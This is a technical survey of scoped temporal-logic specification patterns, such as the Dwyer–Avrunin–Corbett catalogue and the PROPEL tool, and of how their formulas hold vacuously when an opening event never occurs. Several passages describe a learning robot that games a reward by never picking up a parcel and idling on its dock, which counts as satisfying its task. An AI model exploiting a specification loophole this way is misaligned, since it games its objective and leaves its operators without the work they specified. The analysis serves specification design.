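# Scoped temporal property patterns whose opening event never occurs

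## Temporal task specifications, scopes and vacuous truth

A temporal task specification states the order in which events may or must happen while a system runs, precisely enough for a program to check it against a record of the run. Hardware and software engineers have long used such specifications to verify designs. Researchers now also use them to set tasks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its behaviour from numerical rewards. Many specifications apply only to a part of the run that starts with an opening event, such as the part after a login or between take-off and landing. If the opening event never happens, most of these specifications count as satisfied.

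*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must pick up a box and then deliver it, a task summarised as "Do A, then B". Suppose an operator instead tells a warehouse robot, "after picking up the parcel, deliver it". The robot satisfies this instruction if it picks up the parcel and delivers it, but also if it stays on its charging dock all day, because the duty to deliver begins only with a pickup. Staying on the dock is the safest way to comply, since the robot can break the instruction only once it has a parcel.

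### Traces and temporal operators

Before a program can check a run, someone has to choose which basic statements (propositions) about it to track. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from formal specifications, uses the standard method, a labelling function that gives the set of propositions true in each state of the environment. The sequence of these sets is the trace of the run. Let Q stand for the pickup and P for the delivery. Then a robot that picks up the parcel, travels and delivers it has the three-state trace {Q} { } {P}, and the robot that never leaves its dock has the trace { } { } { }.

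Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to propositional logic, whose connectives are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first state.

| Formula | Meaning | Satisfying trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| G a (always) | a holds in every state | {a} {a} {a} {a} | {a} {a} { } {a} |
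| F a (eventually) | a holds now or in some later state | { } { } {a} { } | { } { } { } { } |
| X a (next) | a holds in the next state | { } {a} { } | {a} { } {a} |
| a U b (strong until) | b holds in some state, and a holds in every state before it | {a} {a} {b} { } | {a} {a} {a} {a} |
| a W b (weak until) | the same as a U b, except that a may also hold throughout without any b | {a} {a} {a} {a} | {a} { } {b} { } |

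The two forms of "until" differ only on traces where b never occurs. On such a trace, strong until (a U b) is false, while weak until (a W b) is true if a always holds. The formula a W b abbreviates (a U b) ∨ G a. The English word "until" does not distinguish the two, and people who work with the logic confuse them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) showed students and researchers a formula next to a trace and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. The most common error was mistaking U for W, and so believing that b may never occur when the formula requires it. This error accounted for 29 answers from a class of 57 students and 2 from a group of 29 researchers who all had some experience with LTL.

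Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces, which suit a server or a circuit that never stops. A learning agent usually trains in episodes that end, and LTLf adapts the logic to these finite traces. The syntax is the same, and the differences come from the last state. There, X a is false whatever a is, because no next state exists. This is the "strong" next; a "weak" next is true in the last state by default. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) asked for a plain description of red ∧ ¬X(blue). Four respondents, one of them from a symposium on finite-trace logics, answered that the second state must not be blue, overlooking that a trace with a single red state also satisfies the formula.

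Combinations of G and F change more drastically. On an infinite trace, G F a means that a occurs infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that on a finite trace it means only that a holds in the last state. For example, { } { } {a} satisfies it and {a} {a} { } does not. Some formulas that infinite traces can satisfy are not satisfied by any finite trace. One example requires that a happens at least once, that every a has a b after it and every b an a after it, and that the two never coincide. An infinite trace can satisfy this by alternating a and b for ever, but a finite trace cannot, because its last a or b has no later event to match it.

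The formula for the delivery instruction, G(Q → F P), is more stable. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, asked which formulas keep their truth value when a finite trace is followed by an endless tail of states in which only a special "end" marker is true. They found that all but one of the standard constraints of Declare, a language for describing business processes, do so, including G(Q → F P), which Declare calls "response". However, a finite trace does add a deadline. A robot that picks up the parcel in the second-to-last state and cannot deliver it before the trace ends violates the formula, while a robot that leaves the parcel on the shelf does not.

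### Scopes and their delimiters

A property's scope is the part of a trace over which the property must hold. The definition comes from *Property Specification Scopes*, a page of the catalogue of specification patterns by Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett. A scope has two delimiters, each a state or event. It starts at the first, here called the opening event, Q, and runs up to but does not include the second, the closing event, R. If Q is the pickup and R is the robot's return to its dock, then "between pickup and return, keep the parcel upright" covers only the first two states of {Q} { } {R} { }. An "after Q" scope has no closing event and lasts until the trace ends.

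A "before R" scope opens when the trace starts, so the robot cannot keep it from opening. Its only delimiter is the closing event, R, which may never occur. If a robot is told "before returning to the dock, deliver the parcel" and never returns, it is unclear whether there was ever a stretch "before the return". For all five of its kinds of scope, the catalogue treats the specification as true if the delimiters do not occur. Under this rule, a robot can wander the aisles indefinitely, deliver nothing and still comply.

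LTL has no construct for scopes, so specification writers have to build them from implications and untils. The choice between these operators determines whether a formula holds when the opening event Q never occurs.

### Vacuous satisfaction

Computer scientists who verify hardware encountered the idle robot problem in another form. Their stock example is the rule that a grant must follow every request, G(request → F grant). On the trace { } { } { } { }, "request" is false in every state. An implication with a false "if" part is true, so request → F grant holds in all four states and the whole formula holds on the trace. The result would be the same if any other formula replaced F grant, even one that is always false.

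Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, call satisfaction vacuous when part of the formula is irrelevant to its being satisfied. Antecedent failure, a name they trace to Beatty and Bryant in 1994, occurs when the "if" part of a conditional never becomes true. It is the most common way for a formula to hold vacuously, but not the only one. On the trace {grant} {grant} {grant}, the same rule holds vacuously because a grant occurs in every state, so it makes no difference whether there was a request.

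Vacuity in this sense is a property of a formula together with a trace, or with a system and all its traces. For example, G(request → F grant) holds vacuously on a trace without requests and non-vacuously on {request} { } {grant}. To compare specification languages, we also need to know something about the formula alone, which is whether a trace without the opening event can satisfy it.

### When a formula demands its opening event

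A formula φ demands Q when no trace without Q satisfies it. The test is to add the condition that Q never happens and see whether anything survives:

φ demands Q exactly when φ ∧ G ¬Q is unsatisfiable.

This is a case of a general fact that De Giacomo and colleagues state: one formula implies another exactly when no trace satisfies both the first and the negation of the second. Since G ¬Q is the negation of F Q, the test checks whether φ implies F Q. A program can run it, although the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms can take exponential time on large formulas. Short formulas can be checked by hand.

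The idle trace { } { } { } satisfies both the response formula G(Q → F P) and G ¬Q, so the response formula fails the test. Every trace without Q satisfies this formula, whatever else happens on the trace.

A formula that fails the test can still rule out some traces on which Q never occurs. The formula ¬P W Q, "no delivery before a pickup", fails because the trace { } { } { } satisfies it without any Q. But the trace { } {P} { } violates it, because a delivery occurs without a pickup.

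The formula ¬Q U (Q ∧ F P) requires Q to occur. By the definition of strong until, a satisfying trace must have a state in which Q ∧ F P holds, so it cannot also satisfy G ¬Q. The formula corresponds to "Do A, then B", such as picking up a parcel and delivering it at that moment or later. If W replaces U, Q need not occur, because ¬Q W (Q ∧ F P) holds on any trace where ¬Q holds throughout.

The formula that demands Q, ¬Q U (Q ∧ F P), does not imply the response formula, G(Q → F P), because it constrains only the first pickup. On the trace {Q} {P} {Q} { }, the robot delivers one parcel and then picks up another that it never delivers. This trace satisfies the first formula but violates the second, which applies to every pickup. An author who wants to require at least one pickup, and a delivery after every pickup, can write F Q ∧ G(Q → F P). One of the infinite-trace tasks that Guo and colleagues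 use similarly pairs G(b → F g), "after every visit to the blue zone, visit the green one", with G F b, which requires the agent to visit the blue zone infinitely often and so prevents it from satisfying the first clause vacuously.

### From formula to reward

Reinforcement learning maximises a number, but a formula is only true or false, and its truth value is often unknown until the end of the run. That value also depends on the history, so the same warehouse position can be a success or a failure depending on whether the robot picked up a parcel earlier. The usual remedy, which Olivieri and colleagues set out, is to translate the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the trace one state at a time and stores only what is needed to evaluate the formula. The learner then works with pairs of environment and automaton states, and the reward depends on whether the automaton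 ends in an accepting state. A variant for infinite traces, the Büchi automaton, accepts a run that visits accepting states infinitely often. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, instead rewrites the formula after every step into the part that the rest of the trace still has to fulfil.

Of the automata for the two delivery formulas, only the one for G(Q → F P) starts in an accepting state. It needs two states, "nothing owed", where it starts, and "delivery owed". A pickup moves it from the first to the second, and a delivery moves it back. The automaton for ¬Q U (Q ∧ F P) has three states, "waiting", "carrying" and "delivered", and only "delivered" is accepting. An agent that does nothing therefore stays in an accepting state under the first formula and never reaches one under the second.

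The simplest reward pays a fixed amount c > 0 at the end of an episode if the trace satisfies the formula, and nothing otherwise. Write π for the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, and τ for a trace that the policy produces. The satisfaction probability is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 on success and 0 on failure:

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(τ ⊨ φ)].

The expected reward is c times this quantity, so the same policies maximise both. Suppose a robot that picks up the parcel delivers it with probability d. Under G(Q → F P), always picking up the parcel scores d and never picking it up scores 1, so if d < 1 the best policy is to stay on the dock. Under ¬Q U (Q ∧ F P), always picking up the parcel still scores d, but never picking it up scores 0.

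Early training has the same effect. Rewards based on formulas are usually hard to learn from, because an untrained agent almost never completes the task and so almost never receives one. Under G(Q → F P), however, an agent that has not yet learned to grip anything receives the full reward in every episode. Extra rewards for progress through the automaton may not help. One such scheme rewards the agent for moving closer to acceptance, but the intermediate rewards cancel out over an episode. Bacchiani proves that this scheme does not change the set of optimal policies, so if staying on the dock was optimal before, it remains optimal.

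Vacuity was first studied in verification, where the system being examined is fixed. In Gurfinkel and Chechik's example, the environment controls the requests, and if none ever arrives, the property passes vacuously because of a fault in the environment that an engineer can find and correct. A learner, by contrast, produces its own traces, and training shifts it towards those that earn more reward. How far it can exploit an unopened scope depends on how much influence it has over Q. If Q is a pickup, the robot can avoid it without penalty, because picking something up is its own action. If Q is a customer's request, the robot can't prevent it unless it can learn to stay out of the aisles where customers make requests.

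## The Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett catalogue, where every scope is optional

Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett wrote their catalogue for engineers who had a model checker, a program that tests every possible run of a finite model against a specification, but struggled to write the temporal logic it takes as input. Their example is the rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of the doors there. Writing this rule in LTL takes five nested untils. With the catalogue, an engineer picks a pattern (what must happen) and a scope (when it must hold), looks up the formula for that pair and fills in the events.

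### The survey

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett first proposed the catalogue in 1998, with little evidence for its main assumption, that most specifications people write fall into a few kinds. To look for evidence, they asked in spring 1998 for examples of requirements that existing tools could check (*Survey of Property Specifications*, the project's web page). They took others from 34 published papers and from student projects in Dwyer's graduate course, and reported the results in 1999 in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering hardware and communication protocols, avionics, operating systems and databases, among other areas.

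Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett compared each specification with the catalogue by hand, and 511 specifications (92%) matched one of its patterns. The matches include some of the about ten specifications that were clearly wrong. The authors counted these when they could tell what the writer had meant and the intended property fitted a pattern. The 511 matches divide as follows.

| Pattern | Global | Before R | After Q | Between Q and R | After Q until R | Total |
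|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response (S follows every P) | 241 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 245 |
| Universality (P holds throughout) | 110 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 119 |
| Absence (P never occurs) | 41 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 9 | 85 |
| Existence (P occurs) | 12 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| Precedence (no P before the first S) | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Response chain | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Precedence chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
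| Bounded existence (P occurs a limited number of times) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All patterns | 438 | 8 | 25 | 29 | 11 | 511 |

The global scope, which covers the whole run, accounts for 438 of the 511 matches. A global specification can still be conditional. More than half of the 438 are response properties, such as this rule for another lift in the survey: if someone presses a landing button, the lift will arrive at that landing with its doors open. A run in which nobody presses the button satisfies the rule. Only 25 properties, about 5% of the matches, require something to happen whatever else the run contains. Twelve are global existence properties, and Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett classified the other 13 under universality because they require an event infinitely often.

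The other 73 specifications have scopes with delimiters, but the survey is weak evidence of how often engineers used such scopes unprompted. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the 555 specifications, 165 before the catalogue existed and 139 afterwards. Non-global scopes appear in 5% of the earlier group and 33% of the later one, or about 46 specifications, so most of the 73 came from people who already had a list of scopes to choose from. Dwyer and colleagues had expected something like this, since an engineer with ready-made formulas may try more complicated properties, though they warn that the groups are small.

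### Five scopes and the rule for missing delimiters

Besides the global scope, the catalogue has four scopes with delimiters. "Before R" runs from the start of the trace to the first R, and "after Q" from the first Q to the end. "Between Q and R" covers any stretch from a Q to the next R. "After Q until R" covers the same stretches, but if no R follows a Q, it also covers the stretch from that Q to the end of the trace.

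Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett write that "a scope itself should be interpreted as optional", so a specification is true if its scope's delimiters never occur. This rule is clear for "after Q" and "before R", which have one delimiter each, but less clear for a scope with two, because one may occur without the other. For example, a robot might pick up a parcel (Q) and never return to its dock (R).

Bryndin's master's thesis, *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns* (2010), which checks many of the catalogue's formulas by hand, defines a scope more exactly, as a set of intervals, each a run of consecutive positions in the trace. Existence of P means that every interval contains a P, and absence means that no interval does. If Q never occurs, "after Q", "between Q and R" and "after Q until R" all yield an empty set, so existence and absence both hold because there is no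 interval to violate them. If Q occurs but R never does, "between Q and R" still yields an empty set, because its intervals need an R to close them, whereas "after Q until R" yields an interval from Q to the end of the trace.

Bryndin also offers a "strong existence" pattern, which additionally requires the set to be non-empty. For "after Q" its formula is F(Q ∧ F P), which is false on every trace where Q never occurs. The catalogue has no such variant.

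### The formulas for existence and absence

*Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the catalogue's page of LTL formulas, gives these for the two patterns. (The page has a stray bracket in the formula for existence "after Q", omitted here.)

| Scope | Existence: P occurs | Absence: P does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Global | F P | G ¬P |
| Before R | ¬R W (P ∧ ¬R) | F R → (¬P U R) |
| After Q | G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F P) | G(Q → G ¬P) |
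| Between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬R W (P ∧ ¬R))) | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)) |
| After Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬R U (P ∧ ¬R))) | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)) |

Testing a formula on traces that violate the pattern in any non-empty scope shows what the formula requires when a delimiter is missing. For existence, P never occurs, so the traces are { } { } { } with no delimiter, { } {Q} { } with only Q, and { } {R} { } with only R. For absence, P occurs in every state, so the traces are {P} {P} {P}, {P} {P, Q} {P} and {P} {P, R} {P}. The two patterns have the same verdicts, so one table covers both.

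| Scope | No Q, no R | Q, no R | R, no Q | Part that decides, existence | Part that decides, absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | violated | violated | violated | F P | G ¬P |
| Before R | satisfied | satisfied | violated | W accepts ¬R throughout | F R in the "if" part |
| After Q | satisfied | violated | satisfied | the alternative G ¬Q | Q in the "if" part |
| Between Q and R | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | Q in the "if" part; without R, the W | Q and F R in the "if" part |
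| After Q until R | satisfied | violated | satisfied | Q in the "if" part; after Q, the U | Q in the "if" part; after Q, the W |

Adding a P cannot make an existence formula false, and removing one cannot make an absence formula false. "Satisfied" in the table therefore means that the formula does not restrict P when the delimiters occur in that way.

Of the ten formulas, only F P requires any event to occur. The idle trace { } { } { } satisfies the other nine. An existence property with any scope other than the global one requires P only if the scope opens or, for "before R", if it closes.

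The scopes "between Q and R" and "after Q until R" give different results for a robot that picks up a parcel (Q) but never delivers it (P) or returns (R). If its instruction is to deliver between pickup and return, the robot complies because it never returns. The formula contains ¬R W (P ∧ ¬R), which holds if ¬R continues forever. If the instruction is to deliver after pickup until return, the same robot violates it. This formula differs only in having U in place of W, so once Q has occurred without R, a P must follow. In the survey, eight existence properties had the "between" scope and one had "after Q until R".

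Weak until has the opposite effect in the absence formulas. The "after Q until R" formula has ¬P, not ¬R, on the left of the W, so if R never occurs, P remains forbidden for the rest of the trace. A strong until would also require R, the robot's return, to occur, even though the rule was only meant to forbid P.

Absence "before R" is the most surprising of the ten. Suppose a robot must not enter the staff corridor before it has returned to its dock. Under the catalogue's formula, F R → (¬P U R), a robot that never returns may enter the corridor at any time, because the prohibition applies only if F R holds. Most people would expect the corridor to stay closed until the robot returns, and the formula ¬P W R would keep it closed even if the robot never does. A more recent generalisation of the catalogue, *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024), uses a scope of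 this kind called "until", which covers the path up to the first closing event, or the full path if there is none.

The robot can avoid an "after Q" duty by never starting something, a "before R" duty by never finishing it, and a "between Q and R" duty by either means.

### Why the rule suited verification

Optional scopes were a sensible default for the catalogue's users. A model checker reports a failure if even one run of the model violates the property, and almost any model of a lift includes runs in which nobody calls it. If the rule about arriving at most twice also required a call, those runs would violate it and every correct lift would fail. The engineer would learn only that sometimes nobody calls the lift. With an optional scope, the rule constrains only the runs in which someone does.

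Engineers also rarely rely on one property. The lift rule has the form G((call ∧ F open) → …), so a lift that never opens its doors after a call satisfies it, however often it passes the floor. That lift violates a separate response property, which requires the doors to open after every call. Each formula can stay narrow as long as somebody writes the others, and the large number of response properties in the survey suggests that people usually did.

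The lift's design is also fixed before the check. A fault in the model that prevents every call would let the property pass, but checking does not make such a fault more likely. Training, however, can push an agent towards runs in which the scope never opens.

### Which opening event counts

Some runs contain several Qs, and the verdict can then depend on which of them opens the scope. *Property Specification Scopes* settles this for "before" and "after" by using the first occurrence, which the authors say matches the specifications they had seen. They add that the last occurrence would work equally well and that the formulas are easy to convert. (On an infinite trace, a last Q need not exist.)

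In the trace {Q} {P} {Q} { }, the robot delivers its first parcel and keeps the second. The catalogue's formula for existence "after Q", G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F P), is true here because a delivery follows the first pickup. It would be false if the scope began at the last Q instead. The trace also fails the response formula G(Q → F P), which applies to every pickup. Later work that reuses the catalogue does not always distinguish this response formula from existence "after Q". *Consistency of Property Specification Patterns with Boolean and Constrained Numerical Signals* (Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues, 2017) translates "After a, P eventually holds" as G(a → F P). The same English sentence therefore has a stricter meaning in that paper than in the catalogue, although a trace without the opening event satisfies both versions.

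The catalogue defines "between" as covering "any part of the execution" from one event to the other, but doesn't specify where a stretch begins if Q occurs twice before R. Bryndin points out that the accompanying drawing suggests the longest stretch, starting at the first Q. The formulas instead apply to every Q, since they have the form G(Q ∧ … → …). A third reading counts only the last Q before R. *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* (2022) describes a language for checking recorded signals that uses this reading. On the trace {Q} {P} {Q} {R}, each reading gives a different pair of verdicts for the absence and existence of P.

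| Which Q opens the scope | Existence of P | Absence of P |
|---|---|---|
| Every Q (the catalogue's formulas) | violated | violated |
| The first Q | satisfied | violated |
| The last Q before R | violated | satisfied |

For absence, the every-Q and first-Q readings always agree, because the stretch from the first Q contains the stretches from all later ones. For existence, the every-Q reading agrees with the last-Q reading, because the stretch from the last Q is the shortest and so the hardest to satisfy. For example, a robot might pick up a parcel, deliver it, pick up another and bring that one back to the dock. This violates "between pickup and return, deliver" under the catalogue's formula, because the robot delivers nothing after the second pickup. It satisfies the property under the catalogue's drawing, where the stretch starts at the first pickup.

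Bryndin follows the formulas and lets every Q start an interval. Cabrera Castillos, Dadeau and colleagues (2013) follow the drawing in *A Compositional Automata-based Semantics for Property Patterns*. They built one automaton for each pattern and one for each scope, with a placeholder state in each scope automaton for the pattern. They derived the pattern automata from the catalogue's global formulas and the scope automata from its universality formulas, then combined them and used a software tool to compare the results with the catalogue's remaining 36 formulas. Several did not match, including "between" and "after Q until R" formulas that count every Q, and the formula for precedence "after Q", which accepts any Q where only the first should count.

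Both sides of the comparison come from the same catalogue, so the mismatches show that its formulas are inconsistent with each other, but not which formula an engineer would have wanted. None of the mismatches affects a run in which the opening event, Q, never occurs, because for every scope that has a Q, the catalogue's formula and its replacement are both true on such a run.

### Where a scope begins and ends

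A scope includes its opening state and excludes its closing state. Dwyer and colleagues chose this convention because it is easy to write in LTL and because nearly all the non-global specifications in their survey followed it, though three did the reverse. In event-based formalisms, where two events cannot coincide, the scope excludes both the events that open and close it.

The choice matters when P holds in the same state as a delimiter. If the delivery point is the dock, the robot delivers the parcel in the same state in which it returns, as in {Q} { } {P, R}. The delivery then falls outside the scope, so existence "between Q and R" is false on this trace and absence is true. Both verdicts would be reversed if the scope included its closing state. A delivery in the same state as the pickup, as in {P, Q} { } {R}, falls inside the scope.

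If Q and R coincide, the stretch between them is empty, and it is debatable whether an empty stretch without a P violates existence. The catalogue's "between" formula excludes this case with the condition Q ∧ ¬R, so {Q, R} { } satisfies it. *Events in Property Patterns*, by Chechik and Păun, extends the catalogue to changes in a variable's value and also rewrites several of the original formulas. Its formula for the same property is G((Q ∧ F R) → (¬(¬P U R) ∧ ¬R)), which is false on {Q, R} { }. A robot that picks up a parcel while standing on its dock would therefore violate this version immediately.

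When R holds in the first state, the scope "before R" is empty, because nothing comes before that state. The catalogue's formula for existence in this scope, ¬R W (P ∧ ¬R), is nevertheless false, because ¬R and P ∧ ¬R both fail in the first state. Cabrera Castillos and colleagues call this an oversight and add "R ∨" at the front of the formula. Bryndin sees no decisive argument for either reading and supplies formulas for both. The difference matters if someone uses R to mean "the robot is on its dock" when they intend "the robot returns to its dock". Under the catalogue's formula, a robot that starts its shift on the dock then violates "deliver a parcel before R" in the first state, even if it delivers a parcel later.

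## PROPEL and events required inside the scope

An engineer who needed a variant missing from the catalogue had to rewrite the temporal logic by hand. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts, including George Avrunin, who co-wrote the catalogue, tried to express real requirements with the patterns and found that they did not capture small differences in meaning. *PROPEL* (Smith, Avrunin and colleagues, 2002) describes a tool that makes the writer settle these differences one by one.

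PROPEL, short for "property elucidation", turns each pattern into a template with several open choices. The writer can view the template as a set of phrases to pick from or as a finite automaton in which some transitions, labels and accepting states are optional. A choice in one view updates the other. *User guidance for creating precise and accessible property specifications* (Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, 2006) added a third view, a tree of questions. Once the writer has made every choice, the template becomes an ordinary automaton over finite event traces, which a verification tool can use.

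### Nullity in the Response template

Smith and colleagues give as one example the requirement "After the elevator button is pushed, the elevator closes its doors." They treat it as a response property, with pushing the button as the action and closing the doors as the response. The Response template has six options with two settings each, giving 64 variants.

| Option | What the writer decides | Choice for the lift |
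|---|---|---|
| Pre-arity | Can the action occur several times before the response? | yes |
| Immediacy | Can other events come between action and response? | yes |
| Post-arity | Can the response occur several times after the action? | no |
| Precedency | Can the response occur before the first action? | no |
| Repeatability | Does an action after the response need a new response? | yes |
| Nullity | Must the action ever occur? | no |

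With these choices, the trace push, push, close satisfies the property. The trace close, push, close violates it because the doors close before anyone pushes the button, and push, close, close violates it because the doors close twice after one push.

The template's automaton has three main states, which we can call "start", "response owed" and "responded". An action leads from the first to the second, and a response from the second to the third. If the property is repeatable, another action leads back to "response owed". A trace without the action never reaches "response owed" or "responded", so it can satisfy the property only if "start" is an accepting state. Nullity is the writer's choice of whether "start" is accepting. The matching phrase is "Action may never occur" if it is, and "Action must occur at least once" if it isn't. In the lift example "start" is accepting, so a lift that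 nobody calls satisfies the property.

Suppose the property is repeatable and the writer sets no limits on order, number or intervening events. If the "start" state is accepting, the automaton corresponds to the response formula G(action → F response). If it is non-accepting, the automaton corresponds to F action ∧ G(action → F response), which also requires the action to occur. A writer can therefore get the stronger formula by making "start" non-accepting, without knowing any temporal logic.

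The Precedence template, which forbids one event until another has enabled it, has two choices of this kind. *Experience Modeling and Analyzing Medical Processes* (Avrunin, Clarke and colleagues, 2010) gives the example that staff must put a consultation note in a patient's record before giving chemotherapy. The writer of the property decides whether the automaton accepts a trace that ends before the note and whether it accepts one that ends after the note but before the chemotherapy. All four combinations forbid chemotherapy without an earlier note, but they differ in whether the note must occur and whether chemotherapy must follow it.

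| Ending before the note | Ending after the note, before chemotherapy | What must occur |
|---|---|---|
| accepted | accepted | nothing |
| accepted | rejected | chemotherapy, if there is a note |
| rejected | accepted | the note |
| rejected | rejected | the note, then chemotherapy |

Avrunin and colleagues chose the first combination. Christov, Chen and colleagues had described this property earlier, in *Rigorously Defining and Analyzing Medical Processes*, and pointed out that a trace in which nobody ever files the note satisfies the property. This is reasonable for a hospital, because the modelled process includes patients whose pathology report shows no cancer and who need no chemotherapy.

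### Adding a scope

To add an "after Q" scope, Smith and colleagues put a waiting state before the pattern's states. The automaton begins there and stays there until Q occurs, then moves to the pattern's "start" state. For "after Q until R", the automaton can also leave the pattern's states when R occurs. If the scope is repeatable, R leads back to the waiting state, where another Q can reopen the scope.

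R may arrive while the automaton is still in "start", before any action. Smith and colleagues call this an empty scope, although other events may have occurred in it. For a response property, the verdict then depends on nullity, which is whether the action is allowed never to occur. If the action must occur, the scope has closed too early and the trace violates the property. Otherwise, the empty scope does not violate it.

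This is how nullity affects a response property with the scope "after Q until R":

| Trace | Action may never occur | Action must occur |
|---|---|---|
| no events | satisfied | satisfied |
| action | satisfied | satisfied |
| Q | satisfied | violated |
| Q, R (empty scope) | satisfied | violated |
| Q, action, R | violated | violated |
| Q, action, response, R | satisfied | satisfied |

The first two rows depend on the waiting state being accepting. Smith and colleagues do not say so, but their repeatable scopes would not work otherwise. After Q, action, response, R, the automaton is back in the waiting state, and a trace that ends there has satisfied the property. The "after Q" automaton never returns to its waiting state, but that state serves the same purpose, and none of the phrases for this scope makes a missing Q a violation.

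Nullity changes the verdict on an empty scope but not on a scope that never opened, because a trace without Q never reaches the state that nullity controls.

A "before R" scope opens when the trace starts, so it needs no waiting state. Nullity has a stronger effect here. If the action must occur, the automaton begins in a non-accepting state, so a trace with neither the action nor R violates the property. The same trace would satisfy the catalogue's formula for existence "before R". The warehouse robot from the earlier examples would now violate a "before returning" requirement if it never performed the required action, even if it never returned to its dock.

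### Why "between" looks back

For "between Q and R", Smith and colleagues use the automaton for "after Q until R", changing only the "response owed" state, which becomes accepting. The trace "Q, action" then satisfies the property, because without an R there is no scope in which the missing response could violate it. If R follows, the trace violates the property. They call this a "look-back" scope because the automaton can reject the earlier events only once R has occurred.

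Another of their lift requirements is that the lift must not change direction between the push of the button and its arrival at the requested floor. A lift that changes direction and never arrives satisfies this requirement, so the automaton has to record the change in an accepting state and reject the trace only if the lift arrives.

If "response owed" is the only state made accepting, the design treats unclosed scopes inconsistently when the action must occur. A trace with only Q ends in "start", which is non-accepting under that requirement, so the trace violates the property even though no R has closed the scope. A trace with Q and then the action ends in "response owed" and passes, although the response is missing. To apply the look-back rule consistently, "start" would also have to be accepting, and nullity would matter only when R arrives.

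### The blood transfusion property

The Massachusetts group used PROPEL with nurses and doctors to specify hospital procedures. *Analyzing Medical Processes* (Chen, Avrunin and colleagues, 2008) reports more than 60 formal properties for blood transfusion alone. In *Considering the Exceptional*, Phan, Avrunin and Clarke work through one of them: after a physician orders a transfusion, staff must confirm that a signed consent form is present before they infuse a unit of blood. They express it as a precedence property with an "after" scope. The order opens the scope, and the confirmation enables the infusion. They chose to let staff infuse several units, provided that each infusion has its own confirmation.

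The automaton has five states: "waiting", "ordered", "confirmed", "infused" and "violation". It can't leave "violation" once it gets there.

| Trace | States after each event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| order, confirm, infuse | ordered, confirmed, infused | satisfied |
| order, infuse | ordered, violation | violated |
| order, confirm, infuse, infuse | ordered, confirmed, infused, violation | violated |
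| confirm, order, infuse | waiting, ordered, violation | violated |
| infuse | waiting | satisfied |

In the last trace, someone infuses blood without an order or a confirmed consent form. The property holds because only an order leads out of "waiting". If a physician had ordered the blood, the same infusion would have violated the property, so the property permits the worse breach of procedure. The fourth trace shows the opposite effect. A nurse confirms the consent form before the order arrives, but the confirmation does not count because it came before the scope opened.

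A property without the scope would catch the unordered infusion. Henneman, Cobleigh and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Property Specifications to Improve the Safety of the Blood Transfusion Process*, state the rule without a scope, requiring staff to confirm the presence of a signed consent document before performing a transfusion. As a global precedence property, this rejects the trace that consists only of an infusion. The scoped version was less risky in the hospital study than the table suggests, because the process Chen and colleagues modelled begins after a physician has ordered the transfusion. There would be no guarantee of a prior order with a learning agent that could reach the blood supply without one.

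### Requiring the opening event

A writer can tighten the transfusion property by making "ordered" a non-accepting state. Staff must then confirm consent after every first order, even if they never infuse blood. But the trace without an order still satisfies the property, because "waiting" is still an accepting state.

Smith and colleagues' design has no option that affects what happens when the opening event never occurs. They write that the only choice for scopes is whether they are repeatable, and this choice applies only to "between Q and R" and "after Q until R". The phrases for these two scopes make the writer consider a missing closing event, because they specify whether R must occur for the scope to exist, but no phrase does the same for the opening event, Q.

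The writer also can't require Q through the pattern inside the scope, because Smith and colleagues do not allow an event that delimits the scope to appear in the pattern as well. They impose this restriction to keep the automata simple. The remaining solution is to add a second property, such as global existence of an order, but the writer has to think of it.

The writer's first reading of the English requirement affects which choices PROPEL presents. "After picking up the parcel, deliver it" can be read as a response property with the pickup as its action, which is how Smith and colleagues read their lift sentence. PROPEL then presents nullity as a choice, and the writer has to decide whether the robot must ever pick up a parcel. The sentence can also be read as an existence property that requires a delivery in the scope "after pickup". In that case the writer does not decide whether the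 pickup must happen.

Later work on PROPEL added scope options, but Phan and colleagues describe none that requires the opening event. One option, "subsequent-start-reset", determines whether another Q restarts an open scope. In the trace "order, confirm, order, infuse", restarting the scope at the second order would cancel the earlier confirmation and make the infusion a violation. Phan and colleagues chose not to restart the scope in the transfusion property, so this trace satisfies it.

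Their own extension deals with exceptions, which they had found to be a main reason people specified properties incorrectly. For example, staff may infuse blood without consent if the patient is unconscious and the physician decides the infusion is necessary. The extension adds an accepting exception state and lets the writer choose whether an exceptional event counts only inside the scope and whether it counts only before a violation. Both restrictions apply to the transfusion property. The trace (order, unconscious, infuse) therefore satisfies the property, but (unconscious, order, infuse) does not, because the automaton was still in "waiting" when the exception occurred.

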